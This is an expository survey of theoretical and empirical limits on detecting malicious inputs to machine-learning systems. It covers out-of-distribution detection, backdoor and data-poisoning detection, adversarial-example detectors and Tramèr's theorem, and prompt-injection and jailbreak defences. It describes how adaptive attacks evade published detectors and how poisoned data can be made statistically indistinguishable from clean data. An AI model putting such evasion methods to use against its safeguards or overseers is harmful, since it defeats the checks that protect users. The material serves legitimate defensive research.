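A defender who limits false positives still doesn't know what the attack looks like. The journal version of the theorem covers this difficulty with results on the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on g. Suppose clean items still lie between 0 and 2, and malicious items might lie either between 1 and 3 or between −1 and 1. A detector designed for the right attack reaches an area of 0.875. Against the higher attack, it has to treat items between 1 and 2 as more suspicious than items between 0 and 1, and against the lower attack it has to do the opposite. No scoring rule averages more than 0.75 over the two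 attacks, so a learner that doesn't know which to expect must fall at least 0.125 short of the best detector for one of them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is also unlearnable by this measure when two possible malicious distributions overlap with different parts of the clean data, if the class contains the best scoring rule for each.

Their most general theorem shows that learning is impossible over the family of all possible cases if any two detectors in the class disagree about some item. The proof uses a case in which the clean and malicious sources both always produce that item, so nobody could detect malicious items even with examples. A defender who is sure that the attack differs from clean data can leave this case out of the family, and the proof then no longer applies.

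### Impossibility without overlap

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues also consider the family of all cases in which the supports of the clean and malicious distributions share no items. They prove that detection is unlearnable for this family if the class of detectors has three properties. First, for every item, some detector in the class flags it. Second, there is no limit on how many different items a detector may accept. Third, the class has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a largest number of points that its detectors can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have all three properties.

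A simple class with these properties is the set of detectors that accept one interval of numbers and flag everything else. Suppose half of the clean items equal 1, the other half equal 3, and all the malicious items equal 2. No detector in the class accepts 1 and 3 but flags 2. A detector that accepts everything from 1 to 3 misses every attack and has a risk of g. A detector that accepts only items near 1 has a risk of (1 − g)/2. The first is better if g is below 1/3 and the second if g is above it, so the learner again needs to know g, this time because the class is too limited.

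Allowing more detectors would solve this example. Fang and colleagues prove that if only finitely many different inputs exist, detection with disjoint supports is learnable with a large enough neural network. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. An algorithm could accept exactly the images it saw in training and flag the rest. It would never accept a malicious image, but it would rarely flag a clean one only if its training set were absurdly large.

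Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that if inputs can vary continuously, even a class of all possible detectors isn't enough. Suppose that clean items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learner sees only M of them. Alternatively, suppose the clean data have a narrow gap somewhere in that range, and all the malicious items sit at a single point in the gap. If the gap is narrow enough, M clean items will almost certainly look the same in both cases. The learner doesn't know where a gap might be, so to catch the malicious items it has to flag every point with a fairly high probability. If there is no gap, it then flags a lot of clean items.

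Garov and Chaudhuri show that for every algorithm there is a case with disjoint supports in which its expected error is at least g(1 − g), where g is the fraction of items that are malicious, even if the algorithm knows g. This bound is 25% if half of the items are malicious. If 1% are malicious, it is 0.99%, while a system with no detector has an error of 1%. So when attacks are rare, an algorithm that knows only that the supports are disjoint can guarantee almost no improvement over having no detector.

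The same construction refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable if the class is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and always contains one detector that is nearly the best on both clean and OOD data. In the case with the gap, the detector that accepts everything except the malicious point is perfect on both, but a learner can't tell from clean data where that point is.

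Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that OOD detectors may work better in practice than in theory because nobody chooses both the clean and malicious distributions to make detection as hard as possible. An attacker would like to, but can choose only the malicious distribution, so the clean data would already have to contain a suitable gap, and the attacker would have to find it.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

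Fang and colleagues' definition requires a number of training items, fixed in advance, that is enough for every case in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They add a weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm determines when to stop drawing clean items. It must eventually stop, and its detector must then have the promised accuracy with high probability, but it may need far more items for some clean distributions than for others.

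They also give the algorithm g. If a perfect detector exists, this makes no difference to what is learnable. Suppose an algorithm has total error r when the share is g. Its false positive rate is then at most r/(1 − g) and its miss rate at most r/g. Targeting a small enough r makes both rates as small as desired, and the resulting detector then works for any other share as well.

Knowing g can help when clean and malicious data overlap. In the interval example with g = 10%, the learner can accept everything between 0 and 2 and do as well as any detector. But this doesn't work against every attack. If the malicious items are all between 1 and 1.1, accepting that range gives an error of 10%, while flagging it gives only 4.5%, because few clean items fall there. A learner that has seen only clean data has no reason to flag that range rather than any other.

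A minimum distance between the two supports is enough for non-uniform learnability. Suppose every malicious item is more than τ away from every item the clean distribution can produce, and the learner knows τ. The learner can accept everything within τ of a training item and flag the rest. This detector misses no attacks, because no malicious item is that close to a clean one. Its false positive rate falls as the training items cover more of the clean support.

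If the learner also knows a limit R on how far apart two clean items can be, detection becomes uniformly learnable. The proof divides the region where clean items can lie into M small boxes, each so small that one training item inside it makes the detector accept the whole box. In n dimensions, M is less than (2√n × R/τ)^n. With probability at least 1 − r, the following number of clean items brings the risk down to r:

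(M/r) × ln(M/r)

For R/τ = 10 and a risk of 1%, this comes to about 900,000 items in two dimensions and more than 10^21 in ten. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, so real data may need far fewer items, especially if they fill only a thin part of the space, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Without the limit R, no fixed number of training items is enough, because a line can hold any number of points spaced 2τ apart, and any subset of them could be the clean ones. Training on some of the clean points doesn't help a learner classify the points it hasn't seen.

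An assumption of smoothness can replace the assumption of a minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the supports are disjoint and that one of the two densities is Hölder continuous, meaning that its values at points x and y differ by at most C × |x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If the malicious density is smooth, it must fall to zero toward the clean support, so small balls around the training items contain few attacks. If the clean density is smooth, it must fall to zero near the malicious items, so the learner can detect attacks by accepting only regions where training items are dense. Assuming that the clean density is smooth is more useful against an attacker, who can pack malicious items as tightly as they want but can't change the clean distribution.

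Garov and Chaudhuri prove that in two or more dimensions, disjoint supports and a convex clean support aren't enough to make detection learnable. Convexity means that everything between two clean items is also clean, so the learner could accept anything inside the smallest convex shape that contains its training items. This works on a line, but in two dimensions nearly all the clean items might lie on the edge of a circle. The learner's shape would then have straight sides and miss almost all of the edge, so the detector would flag most new clean items. If the clean distribution also has a density, clean items can't be concentrated on an edge in this way, and detection is learnable non-uniformly.

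### Do adversarial examples meet the distance condition?

Researchers often test OOD detectors on data that obviously differ from the training data. Fang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on handwritten digits that has to flag photographs. They call this far-OOD detection, and a minimum distance between the two kinds of data is plausible there. They say a theory of near-OOD detection, where the two kinds of data have similar content or style, is an open question.

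An attacker who uses optimisation keeps the adversarial example within a distance ε of a clean input, so the distance condition can hold only if τ is smaller than ε. If the attack also works with smaller changes, τ must be smaller still.

With such a small τ, the learner's rule is useless for photographs. It accepts a new clean photo only if some training photo differs from it by less than an attack would. Two pictures of the same dog taken a second apart probably differ by more than that. The rule would catch every adversarial example but also flag practically every new photo.

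The condition may also fail completely. Camera noise changes each picture slightly and might in principle produce the same pattern that an attacker adds. The adversarial image would then lie within the clean support, at a distance of zero, so theorems that assume disjoint supports wouldn't apply. Detection might still be easy if the camera would produce that pattern only once in a billion years.

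Distance also depends on the representation of the input. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that clean and OOD data may be well separated in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. An adversarial example has to change the model's answer, so it may move a long way in this representation even though its pixels hardly change. But an altered cat image that the model classifies as a dog could end up among the clean dog images, in which case the distance condition fails in this representation too. An attacker who knows which representation the detector uses can aim for this overlap.

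Some attacks on chatbots may be far from clean text. A rule that accepts only text close to its training data would flag a forbidden word drawn in ASCII art, but it would also flag harmless ASCII art unless the training data contained similar examples. A forbidden request in ordinary sentences, however, can be close to clean text.

### Poisoned training sets and the value of knowing the attack

A defender inspecting a training set for a backdoor has a similar problem, since they may have clean data for comparison but usually don't know what the attacker added. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a choice between two equally likely hypotheses: either all N training records are clean, or each one is malicious with probability g. A detector succeeds if its error rate stays below a threshold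 r for every allowed pair of clean and malicious distributions.

They compare four detectors, each with at least as much information as the one before:

- one that sees only the trained model and some extra clean records
- one that sees the training set and some extra clean records
- one that sees the training set and knows the clean distribution exactly
- one that sees the training set and knows both distributions exactly

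The detector that knows both distributions can use the likelihood-ratio test, so the limits from the previous section apply to it. The main theorem is about the detector that knows only the clean distribution. If that detector fails, the two with less information also fail, including any detector that looks for backdoors in the finished model.

Pichler and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for detectors that don't know the malicious distribution. If there are infinitely many possible records, such a detector can do no better than guess in the worst case, however many extra clean records the defender has. The worst case is taken over every pair of clean and malicious distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − b, for some fixed b. With b = 0.001, a detector that knew both distributions could classify a single record almost perfectly.

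For example, suppose clean records are drawn evenly from a trillion possibilities. The attacker secretly selects a billion of these at random and draws all the poisoned records from that list. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999, so anyone with the list could tell a clean record from a poisoned one with an average error of 0.05%. To someone without the list, 1,000 poisoned records would look just like 1,000 clean ones, because the records in each set are almost certainly all different and have no visible pattern. The only clue is that a repeat becomes likely after about 40,000 poisoned records, but only after more than a million clean ones.

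For a finite number K of possible records, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. When K is large, it is roughly

N ≥ √(b × K × ln(1/(2r)))

Pichler and colleagues calculate this minimum for several well-known datasets, with b = 0.001 and an error rate of at most 10%.

| Dataset | Possible records | Training records needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 2 million | about 60 |
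| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10^13 | 10^5 |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10^21 | 10^9 |
| MNIST in black and white (handwritten digits) | 10^236 | 10^116 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10^7398 | 10^3697 |

Iris has 150 records, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection there. For the image datasets, it rules out a detector that works against every possible attack. But these figures count every arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. The theorem applies to detectors that must work for any clean distribution over these arrangements. If the clean data were limited to images that resemble photographs, the minimum might be much lower.

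The theorem also allows any malicious distribution that is far enough from the clean one, whether or not training on it plants a backdoor. The attacker with the secret list, for example, might not change the model's behaviour at all. A detector for real backdoors needs to handle only the distributions that plant one, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of these remain hidden.

Pichler and colleagues construct an effective attack that is hidden, but only from a particular kind of detector. Each record in their example is a point in the plane with a label of 1 or −1. Points labelled 1 cluster around (1, 1), and points labelled −1 around (−1, −1). The detector multiplies each point by its label, measures how far the result lies along one chosen direction, and tests whether these measurements have the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction can flip the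 labels of some records and move their points so that the measurements keep the same distribution. With 150 records, about half of them altered, the test did not flag the data (p = 0.24), but the classifier trained on them had a very different boundary between the labels.

The detector failed because it measured the records in only one direction. At right angles to that direction, the average measurement of the altered records moves from 0.78 to −2.78, a shift of about seven standard deviations of the clean measurements. A detector that checked both directions would have easily detected this shift. The attacker would then have needed another way to hide, and in two dimensions, one that still changes the classifier might not exist. With thousands of dimensions, an attacker has many more directions in which to hide changes.

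When few different records are possible, the defender can win without knowing the attack. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with an error rate of r exists if

N > K² × ln(2K/r) / (2g² × (1 − b)²)

Such a detector can count how often each possible record occurs and compare that count with the record's known frequency in clean data. With ten possible records, 10% of the data poisoned and b = 0.001, about 27,000 training records are enough for an error rate of 10%. With a thousand possible records, the formula gives about 500 million. The minimum in the no-free-lunch theorem grows only with the square root of K, so for a wide range of dataset sizes, neither theorem establishes whether detection is possible.

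The same reasoning applies to a detector that judges a single input to a model that may have a backdoor. If the model and the input are equally likely to be both clean or both backdoored, and there are infinitely many possible records, then no detector without information about the attack can do better than guessing in the worst case.

Pichler and colleagues connect their results to OOD detection by treating a whole training set as one item. They prove that OOD detection is learnable for these items if and only if a detector with enough extra clean records can get arbitrarily close to the error rate of a detector that knows both the clean and poisoned distributions. Detection is therefore learnable when enough clean data can make up for not knowing the attack. Clean and poisoned sets are equally likely in this setting, so uncertainty about how often attacks occur plays no role, and the remaining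 difficulty is that the defender doesn't know the attack.

They conclude that a backdoor detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. They write that many published methods make no such assumptions and must therefore fail against many backdoors that nobody has tried on them. They also found that almost all the papers proposing defences tested them only on backdoored models and reported no false positive rate for clean ones. An assumption that is true of a real attacker can make detection much easier. In the example with a trillion possible records, someone who knows the attacker's list can judge a single record almost perfectly, while someone who knows only the clean distribution can do little better than guess, even after seeing a thousand records.

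## Whether adversarial examples can be told from clean inputs

Unlike the defenders in the previous section, who had never seen the attack, someone defending an image classifier can run known attacks on their own model, produce as many adversarial examples as they like, and compare them with clean images. The comparison looks promising at first because the model misclassifies all of these examples, which is unusual for clean images.

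### The case for a statistical difference

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that statistical tests should be able to detect adversarial examples. If altered pictures of cats had exactly the same distribution as the cat pictures in the training set, a classifier that labels nearly all the training pictures correctly would also label nearly all the altered ones correctly, and the attack would fail. A successful attack must therefore produce a different distribution, which a statistical test should detect given enough examples. The argument does not establish how many examples are enough or what the test should measure.

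Grosse and colleagues used a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data came from the same source. The test searches for the smooth function of the input whose average differs most between the batches. That difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They then reshuffled the data thousands of times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and set the threshold so that about 95% of clean batches passed.

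They tried the test on handwritten digits (MNIST), Android apps, and medical measurements from people with and without breast cancer. They counted an attack as detected only if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. For most attacks, a batch of 50 adversarial examples was enough, and testing each class separately reduced the number to 10 in some cases. Attacks that changed very little were harder to detect. One that altered about 20 pixels per digit took a batch of 100. Another, aimed at decision trees (models that classify by a series of yes-or-no questions), altered about one pixel per digit, and the test missed it even with 500 examples. These digits were no further from the training data, as measured by MMD, than unaltered ones.

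A batch test can't identify which inputs are malicious, and the batches in these experiments contained only adversarial examples. Real attackers can send one altered image among thousands of clean ones. So Grosse and colleagues also built a detector for single inputs by adding an extra class to the classifier and training it to put adversarial examples there. On two of the three datasets, it caught more than 80% of them. On the third, it often missed them, but attackers had to make changes 150% larger to fool the model.

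### Tests against informed attackers

These experiments used early attacks, most of which made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner repeated the batch test with a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The test no longer detected 100 altered digits. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it failed even when they altered all 10,000 test images. The attack wasn't designed to evade the test, but its smaller changes made the altered images harder to distinguish from clean ones.

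The extra class did better against an attacker who didn't know about it, catching 98.5% of the digits altered by the new attack. An attacker who did know about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, the detector had to flag 40% of clean photographs to catch 70% of the attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about it.

Another of the ten detectors measured how far an image departs from the patterns along which clean digits usually vary. Altered MNIST digits stood out clearly, but Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how the dataset was made. Its creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. An attacker can avoid creating this difference by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the same measurement showed no detectable difference between clean and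 altered images.

The most successful detector randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know evaded it 98% of the time but had to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. People still couldn't see these larger changes.

In 2019, other researchers published a detector based on a similar idea. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the network's scores for each class change. With ordinary adversarial examples, noise tends to push the scores back towards the true class. The detector reportedly detected 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%.

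In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) made adversarial images whose scores, with and without noise, resembled those of clean images. The detector then flagged at most 2.2% of them but 5% of clean images, which is worse than flagging at random. A new detector trained on these images caught 62.7%, but only 1.7% after the attacker adapted to it. After the detector and attacker had repeatedly adapted to each other, the final detector caught 2.9% of the attacks made after its last round of training.

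Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the scores of clean and adversarial images are not fundamentally distinguishable. Their experiments support the narrower claim that, with this network and this kind of detector, the defender lost because the attacker could always adapt to the latest detector. The images used to train the detector that caught 62.7% must have differed greatly from clean ones in their scores.

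Even when each adversarial image has a normal score, a batch of them can still differ from clean data, for example if every score is close to the average. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, developed an attack that makes a whole batch resemble clean data at every layer of the network. The best existing batch test had caught standard attacks every time with 30 to 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, the new attack made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. With 100 examples per batch, tests at each layer flagged at most 3% of the adversarial batches, no more than they would for clean data.

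The attack also worked against detectors that test single images. One of them had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 95% of standard adversarial examples, but 95% of clean images to catch the same share of the new attack's examples, which is no better than chance.

The defender did better in two cases. With 2,000 adversarial examples, half of them used to tune the test, the best batch test raised an alarm in 78% of trials and gave false alarms in 4%. The batches therefore still differed from clean data, but few defenders will receive 2,000 examples of one attack before it does damage. Keeping the model secret also helped. When the attacker had to prepare the images on another network of the same design, only 46% of them fooled the target, and a test at the most revealing layer detected 84% of batches of 100 images.

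### How a good detector would yield a good classifier

Each of these failures involves a particular detector, and a better one might exist. But Tramèr's theorem, which NIST's taxonomy cites, gives a general reason to expect that it will be hard to find, because anyone who had a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". The attacker may move an image by a distance of at most ε. A detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it gives x the right label and, for every image within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects the image. A detector that rejects everything doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't give x a label.

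Suppose we have such a detector and receive an image z, which may be altered. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on x, meaning that it accepts x and never gives a wrong label to an image within ε of x. Let z be an altered version of x at most ε/2 away. If the detector gives z a label, that label is right. If it rejects z, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The search may find a different image w, but w is at most ε/2 from z and z is at most ε/2 from x, so w is at most ε from x and its label is also right.

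The classifier is therefore right on every input within distance ε/2 of x. The share of images on which an attacker can fool it is no larger than the share on which the detector fails at distance ε. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's.

The halving of the distance has a parallel in error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that the receiver can cope with noise. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If 000 is sent and noise flips one or two digits, the result isn't a valid message, so the receiver detects the error. The receiver then corrects it by picking the nearest valid message. This works for 010, which is one flip from 000, but fails for 011, which is nearer to 111. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes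 correspond to noise.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance ε. Given an input z, the detector runs the classifier on z, searches within ε/2 of z for an image that gets a different label, and rejects z if it finds one. Suppose z is within ε of a clean image x, and the detector accepts z with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of z, including the point halfway between x and z. But this point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector cannot accept z with a wrong label.

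Tramèr states the converse for every measure of distance, but the proof requires a point halfway between the original input and the altered one. Such a point exists under the usual measures for images. For text, distance might be the number of changed characters, and no text is halfway between two that differ by three characters. A classifier that tolerates one changed character therefore gives a detector that tolerates two, but not necessarily three.

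The detector from the converse can also raise many false alarms. It rejects any clean image that lies too close to a point where the classifier's output changes, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The theorem needs no assumption about overlap, because its proof considers one image at a time. It also holds however common attacks are. But it covers only attacks whose measure of distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to show that w is within ε of x. Tramèr points out that the inequality fails for adversarial patches when they are measured in the usual way, by the size of one connected area of changed pixels. Stickers on road signs are an example of such patches.

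### What the published detectors implied

Nobody could run the constructed classifier in practice. If each colour value in a 32 by 32 image may change by up to 4 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, there are about 10^2931 images to search. For a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted image.

The constructed classifier would be a breakthrough even if it were slow, because it needs no more data than the detector did. Human vision already suggests that robust classifiers exist, so one with unlimited computing time may seem unremarkable. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, since current methods seem to lack data. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the accuracy falls on new images.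 *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

The exceptions include artificial problems that researchers have designed using cryptography, on which robust classification is possible in principle but takes an infeasible amount of computation. A fast, robust detector for such a problem would not contradict this, because it would imply only that a slow robust classifier exists.

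Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He added each detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and its classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the share of images where the defence fails. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so it would be robust on at least 56% of images. He then compared this figure with the robust accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the distance. Distances in the table are either the largest change to any colour value or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

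| Images | Detector's limit ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.9 in total | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in total | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per value | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | 10/255 per value | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, the tests were too weak. Most used fixed attacks, and some of the adaptive attacks were poor. The MNIST result in the table can't be right for a worst-case attack. A total change of 8.9 is well above the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace many of the digits with digits from other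 classes.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works. The noise-based detector, listed in the table with a limit of 8/255, passed because its implied accuracy of 66% was below the 79% that classifiers had reached. But Hosseini and colleagues had already reduced it to 2.2%.

Weak tests can't inflate the results of a defence whose robustness is mathematically proven, and the factor of two is clear among such defences. The best classifier with proven robustness on CIFAR-10 was robust on 39% of images at 4/255, and the best such detector was robust on 37% at 8/255, twice the perturbation size.

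Classifiers have improved since then, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks. Among 98 CIFAR-10 models published up to 2024, the best classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack with a limit of 8/255, and 93.6% of clean images. The average under attack was 53%. The detector in the table with a limit of 26/255 implies a classifier with 80% accuracy at 13/255. That would still beat every model on the list, because a model's accuracy under attack cannot increase as the limit rises.

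By the converse, the best model would give a slow detector that is robust at 16/255 on about 75% of images. It would reject or mislabel about a quarter of clean images, which is far too many for a service where attacks are rare. Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65%, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%.

### Whether overlap is the obstacle for images

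If two clean images of different classes lie within distance ε of each other, an attacker could turn one into the other, so no detector can be robust at that distance on both. If many images had such neighbours, reliable detection would be impossible, much as it would be if adversarial and clean inputs overlapped statistically.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close the classes are in four image datasets. They compared every image with every training image of a different class and, for each pair, recorded the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differed by 0.212, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. The classes were closest in a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the closest pair differed by 0.094,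 about three times the limit. That figure excludes three faulty examples, including an image that appeared twice with different labels.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect robust classifier is possible if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each input the class of the nearest clean image. An image altered by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. But this rule requires knowing every image that each class can produce. With only a training set, the nearest known image may belong to the wrong class.

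They also found that the most robust networks did much better on training images than on new ones. This again suggests that the difficulty is learning the right rule from limited data.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest error rate that any classifier could have under attack. If an attacker can move each image by up to ε, two images from different classes that are no more than 2ε apart can be moved to the same point, and a classifier has to get one of them wrong. If 20% of the images in each class can be paired this way, using each image only once, every classifier errs on at least 10% of all the images. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the largest possible pairing gives the exact minimum error rate. When ε = 0, the attacker can't change the images, and the minimum depends only on the total variation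 distance between the classes.

They applied the method to 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. When they limited how much an attacker could change any one colour value, the minimum error was almost always zero. It jumped to 50% at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. When they limited the total change instead, the minimum rose above zero once the limit was large enough. Trained classifiers had higher error than this minimum, especially on CIFAR-10.

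Both studies measured samples, and a much larger set of photographs would include closer pairs from different classes, some of which even people would find ambiguous. Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare, because no test image came close to a training image of another class.

A separation between cats and dogs leads to one between clean and altered images if every picture has one correct label and changes as small as the attacker's don't alter that label. The difference between the model's error rates on clean and adversarial images is then a lower bound on the total variation distance between them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the model was wrong on about 6% of clean images. The attack produced the intended answer for 97% of images, and this answer was wrong for at least 91%, allowing for images that the model had misclassified before the attack. The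 total variation distance was therefore at least 0.85, even though the batch tests could hardly tell clean and adversarial images apart.

A person who compared each picture with the model's answer would catch about 91% of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 6%. The batch tests probably failed because they examined the network's internal responses, where an altered picture of a cat resembled a dog. Much of the evidence that it was a cat may already have been lost.

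Overlap doesn't explain why detectors fail on these images. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. Being misclassified is such a property, but a program that could reliably recognise misclassified images would be a robust classifier, and the defender could use it to label the images directly.

### The same words with different intent

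This reasoning assumes that the picture itself determines the right answer, but the text sent to a language model often doesn't. A pharmacist, a worried parent and a poisoner can all ask which common medicines are dangerous to combine, in the same words. Suppose 10,000 people send this question in a month and ten of them intend harm. A detector given only the text can't tell them apart, and neither could a human reader. If the detector always refuses the question, it stops the ten and turns away 9,990 others. If it refuses at random, its true positive rate still equals its false positive rate.

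For requests like this, the overlap is complete, and neither better training nor more computing time will help. The same problem arises in prompt injection. "Forward this invoice to the accounts department" is a normal instruction in an email from the user's manager and an attack in an email from a fraudster. The defender needs to know who wrote the sentence and can't learn that from its wording.

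Attackers can exploit complete overlap only when ordinary wording gets them what they want. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a provider can refuse all such requests, whatever the sender's intent. The text then determines whether a request counts as malicious. The detector still has to recognise the forbidden request in every wording, language and disguise, which is much like robust classification. Tramèr's theorem is of little use here, because an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt isn't limited to a small distance from the original.

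Detectors of prompt attacks have so far performed much like the image detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including several detectors, against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers introducing the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. These attackers had to search for wordings that each defence would miss, which someone asking the pharmacist's question doesn't have to do.

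## Whether poisoned training data can be told from clean data

Identical training data can come from an honest or a malicious source, just as a pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning can ask a chatbot the same question. A poisoned record also comes without a model's answer for a person to check, whereas an altered picture has one.

### Turning one honest dataset into another

Suppose a file records a million flips of a fair coin, and an attacker wants it to look as if the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. The attacker changes each tail to a head with probability 0.2%. This alters about 1,000 flips, and the new file has exactly the same distribution as a million unaltered flips of a coin with that bias.

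Someone who doesn't know how the coin is weighted can't detect the change, because an honest record of a slightly weighted coin would look the same. Someone who knows the coin is fair expects about 500,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 500, and finds about 501,000. An excess of two standard deviations is suspicious but far from conclusive. In a file of 100 million flips, the same attack would change 100,000 flips and produce an excess of 20 standard deviations, which anyone who knows the coin is fair would detect.

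Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proved that an attacker can make a dataset of N honest records drawn from any distribution U follow any other distribution V by changing TV(U, V) × N records on average. For the two coins, TV is 0.001, which gives the 1,000 changes in a million.

An attacker can turn records drawn from U into records distributed as V by keeping each record x with probability V(x)/U(x), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. The attacker replaces the rest with records that are more common under V than under U, choosing each with probability proportional to V(x) − U(x). The share replaced is the total amount by which U exceeds V, which equals the total variation distance (TV) between them.

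The altered dataset passes as clean only if the defender considers V a possible clean distribution. The theorem on changing U into V therefore helps the attacker only when the defender is unsure what clean data look like, though it covers far more kinds of data than Smirnov's attack. Smirnov's attacker, who shifted scores while keeping their bell curve intact, could fool even a defender who knew the clean distribution exactly.

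Wang and colleagues also proved that telling U from V takes at least about 1/TV clean records. When the right answer depends on telling two very similar distributions apart, a learner needs many clean records, and an attacker needs to change only a small share of them. This led to the conjecture in the paper's title, which is that if a task takes at least n clean records to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a set of N.

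Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks, including one where the learner can only memorise, as when learning a telephone directory. If the directory has a million entries for 10,000 people, about 100 each, an attacker who changes one person's 100 entries to a different number has altered 0.01% of the data. The result is exactly the directory that honest collection would have produced if that person had the other number. The remaining 999,900 entries can't reveal the change, because other people's numbers carry no information about this one, but dialling the number would.

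### Identical data from two machines

In these examples, the poisoned data have the same distribution as some honest data. In a result from control engineering, the poisoned dataset matches an honest one number for number. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, consider an engineer who designs a controller directly from records of a machine's inputs and sensor readings, without knowing the machine's equations. The input records and some of the sensor records are in protected storage. An attacker can change the other sensor records in any way.

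Suppose two machines each record temperature and pressure in separate files, and only the temperature files are protected from tampering. On the first machine, nobody tampers with the data, and the pressure file contains a series of readings p. On the second, the pressure sensor also responds to temperature, so it reads p plus half the temperature. An attacker subtracts half the temperature from every stored pressure reading, which leaves p. Both machines now have the same temperature and pressure files, so any detector must give the same verdict on both. It either misses the attack on the second machine or raises a false alarm on the first.

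More sensors wouldn't solve this, and neither would knowing that the attacker can tamper with only a few of them. Contradictory readings would reveal tampering if the engineer already knew how each sensor responds to the machine's state, but the engineer has to learn those responses from the same data that the attacker may have altered. Shinohara and colleagues also prove that a controller designed from the protected files alone can have as good a worst-case guarantee as one that also uses the unprotected files.

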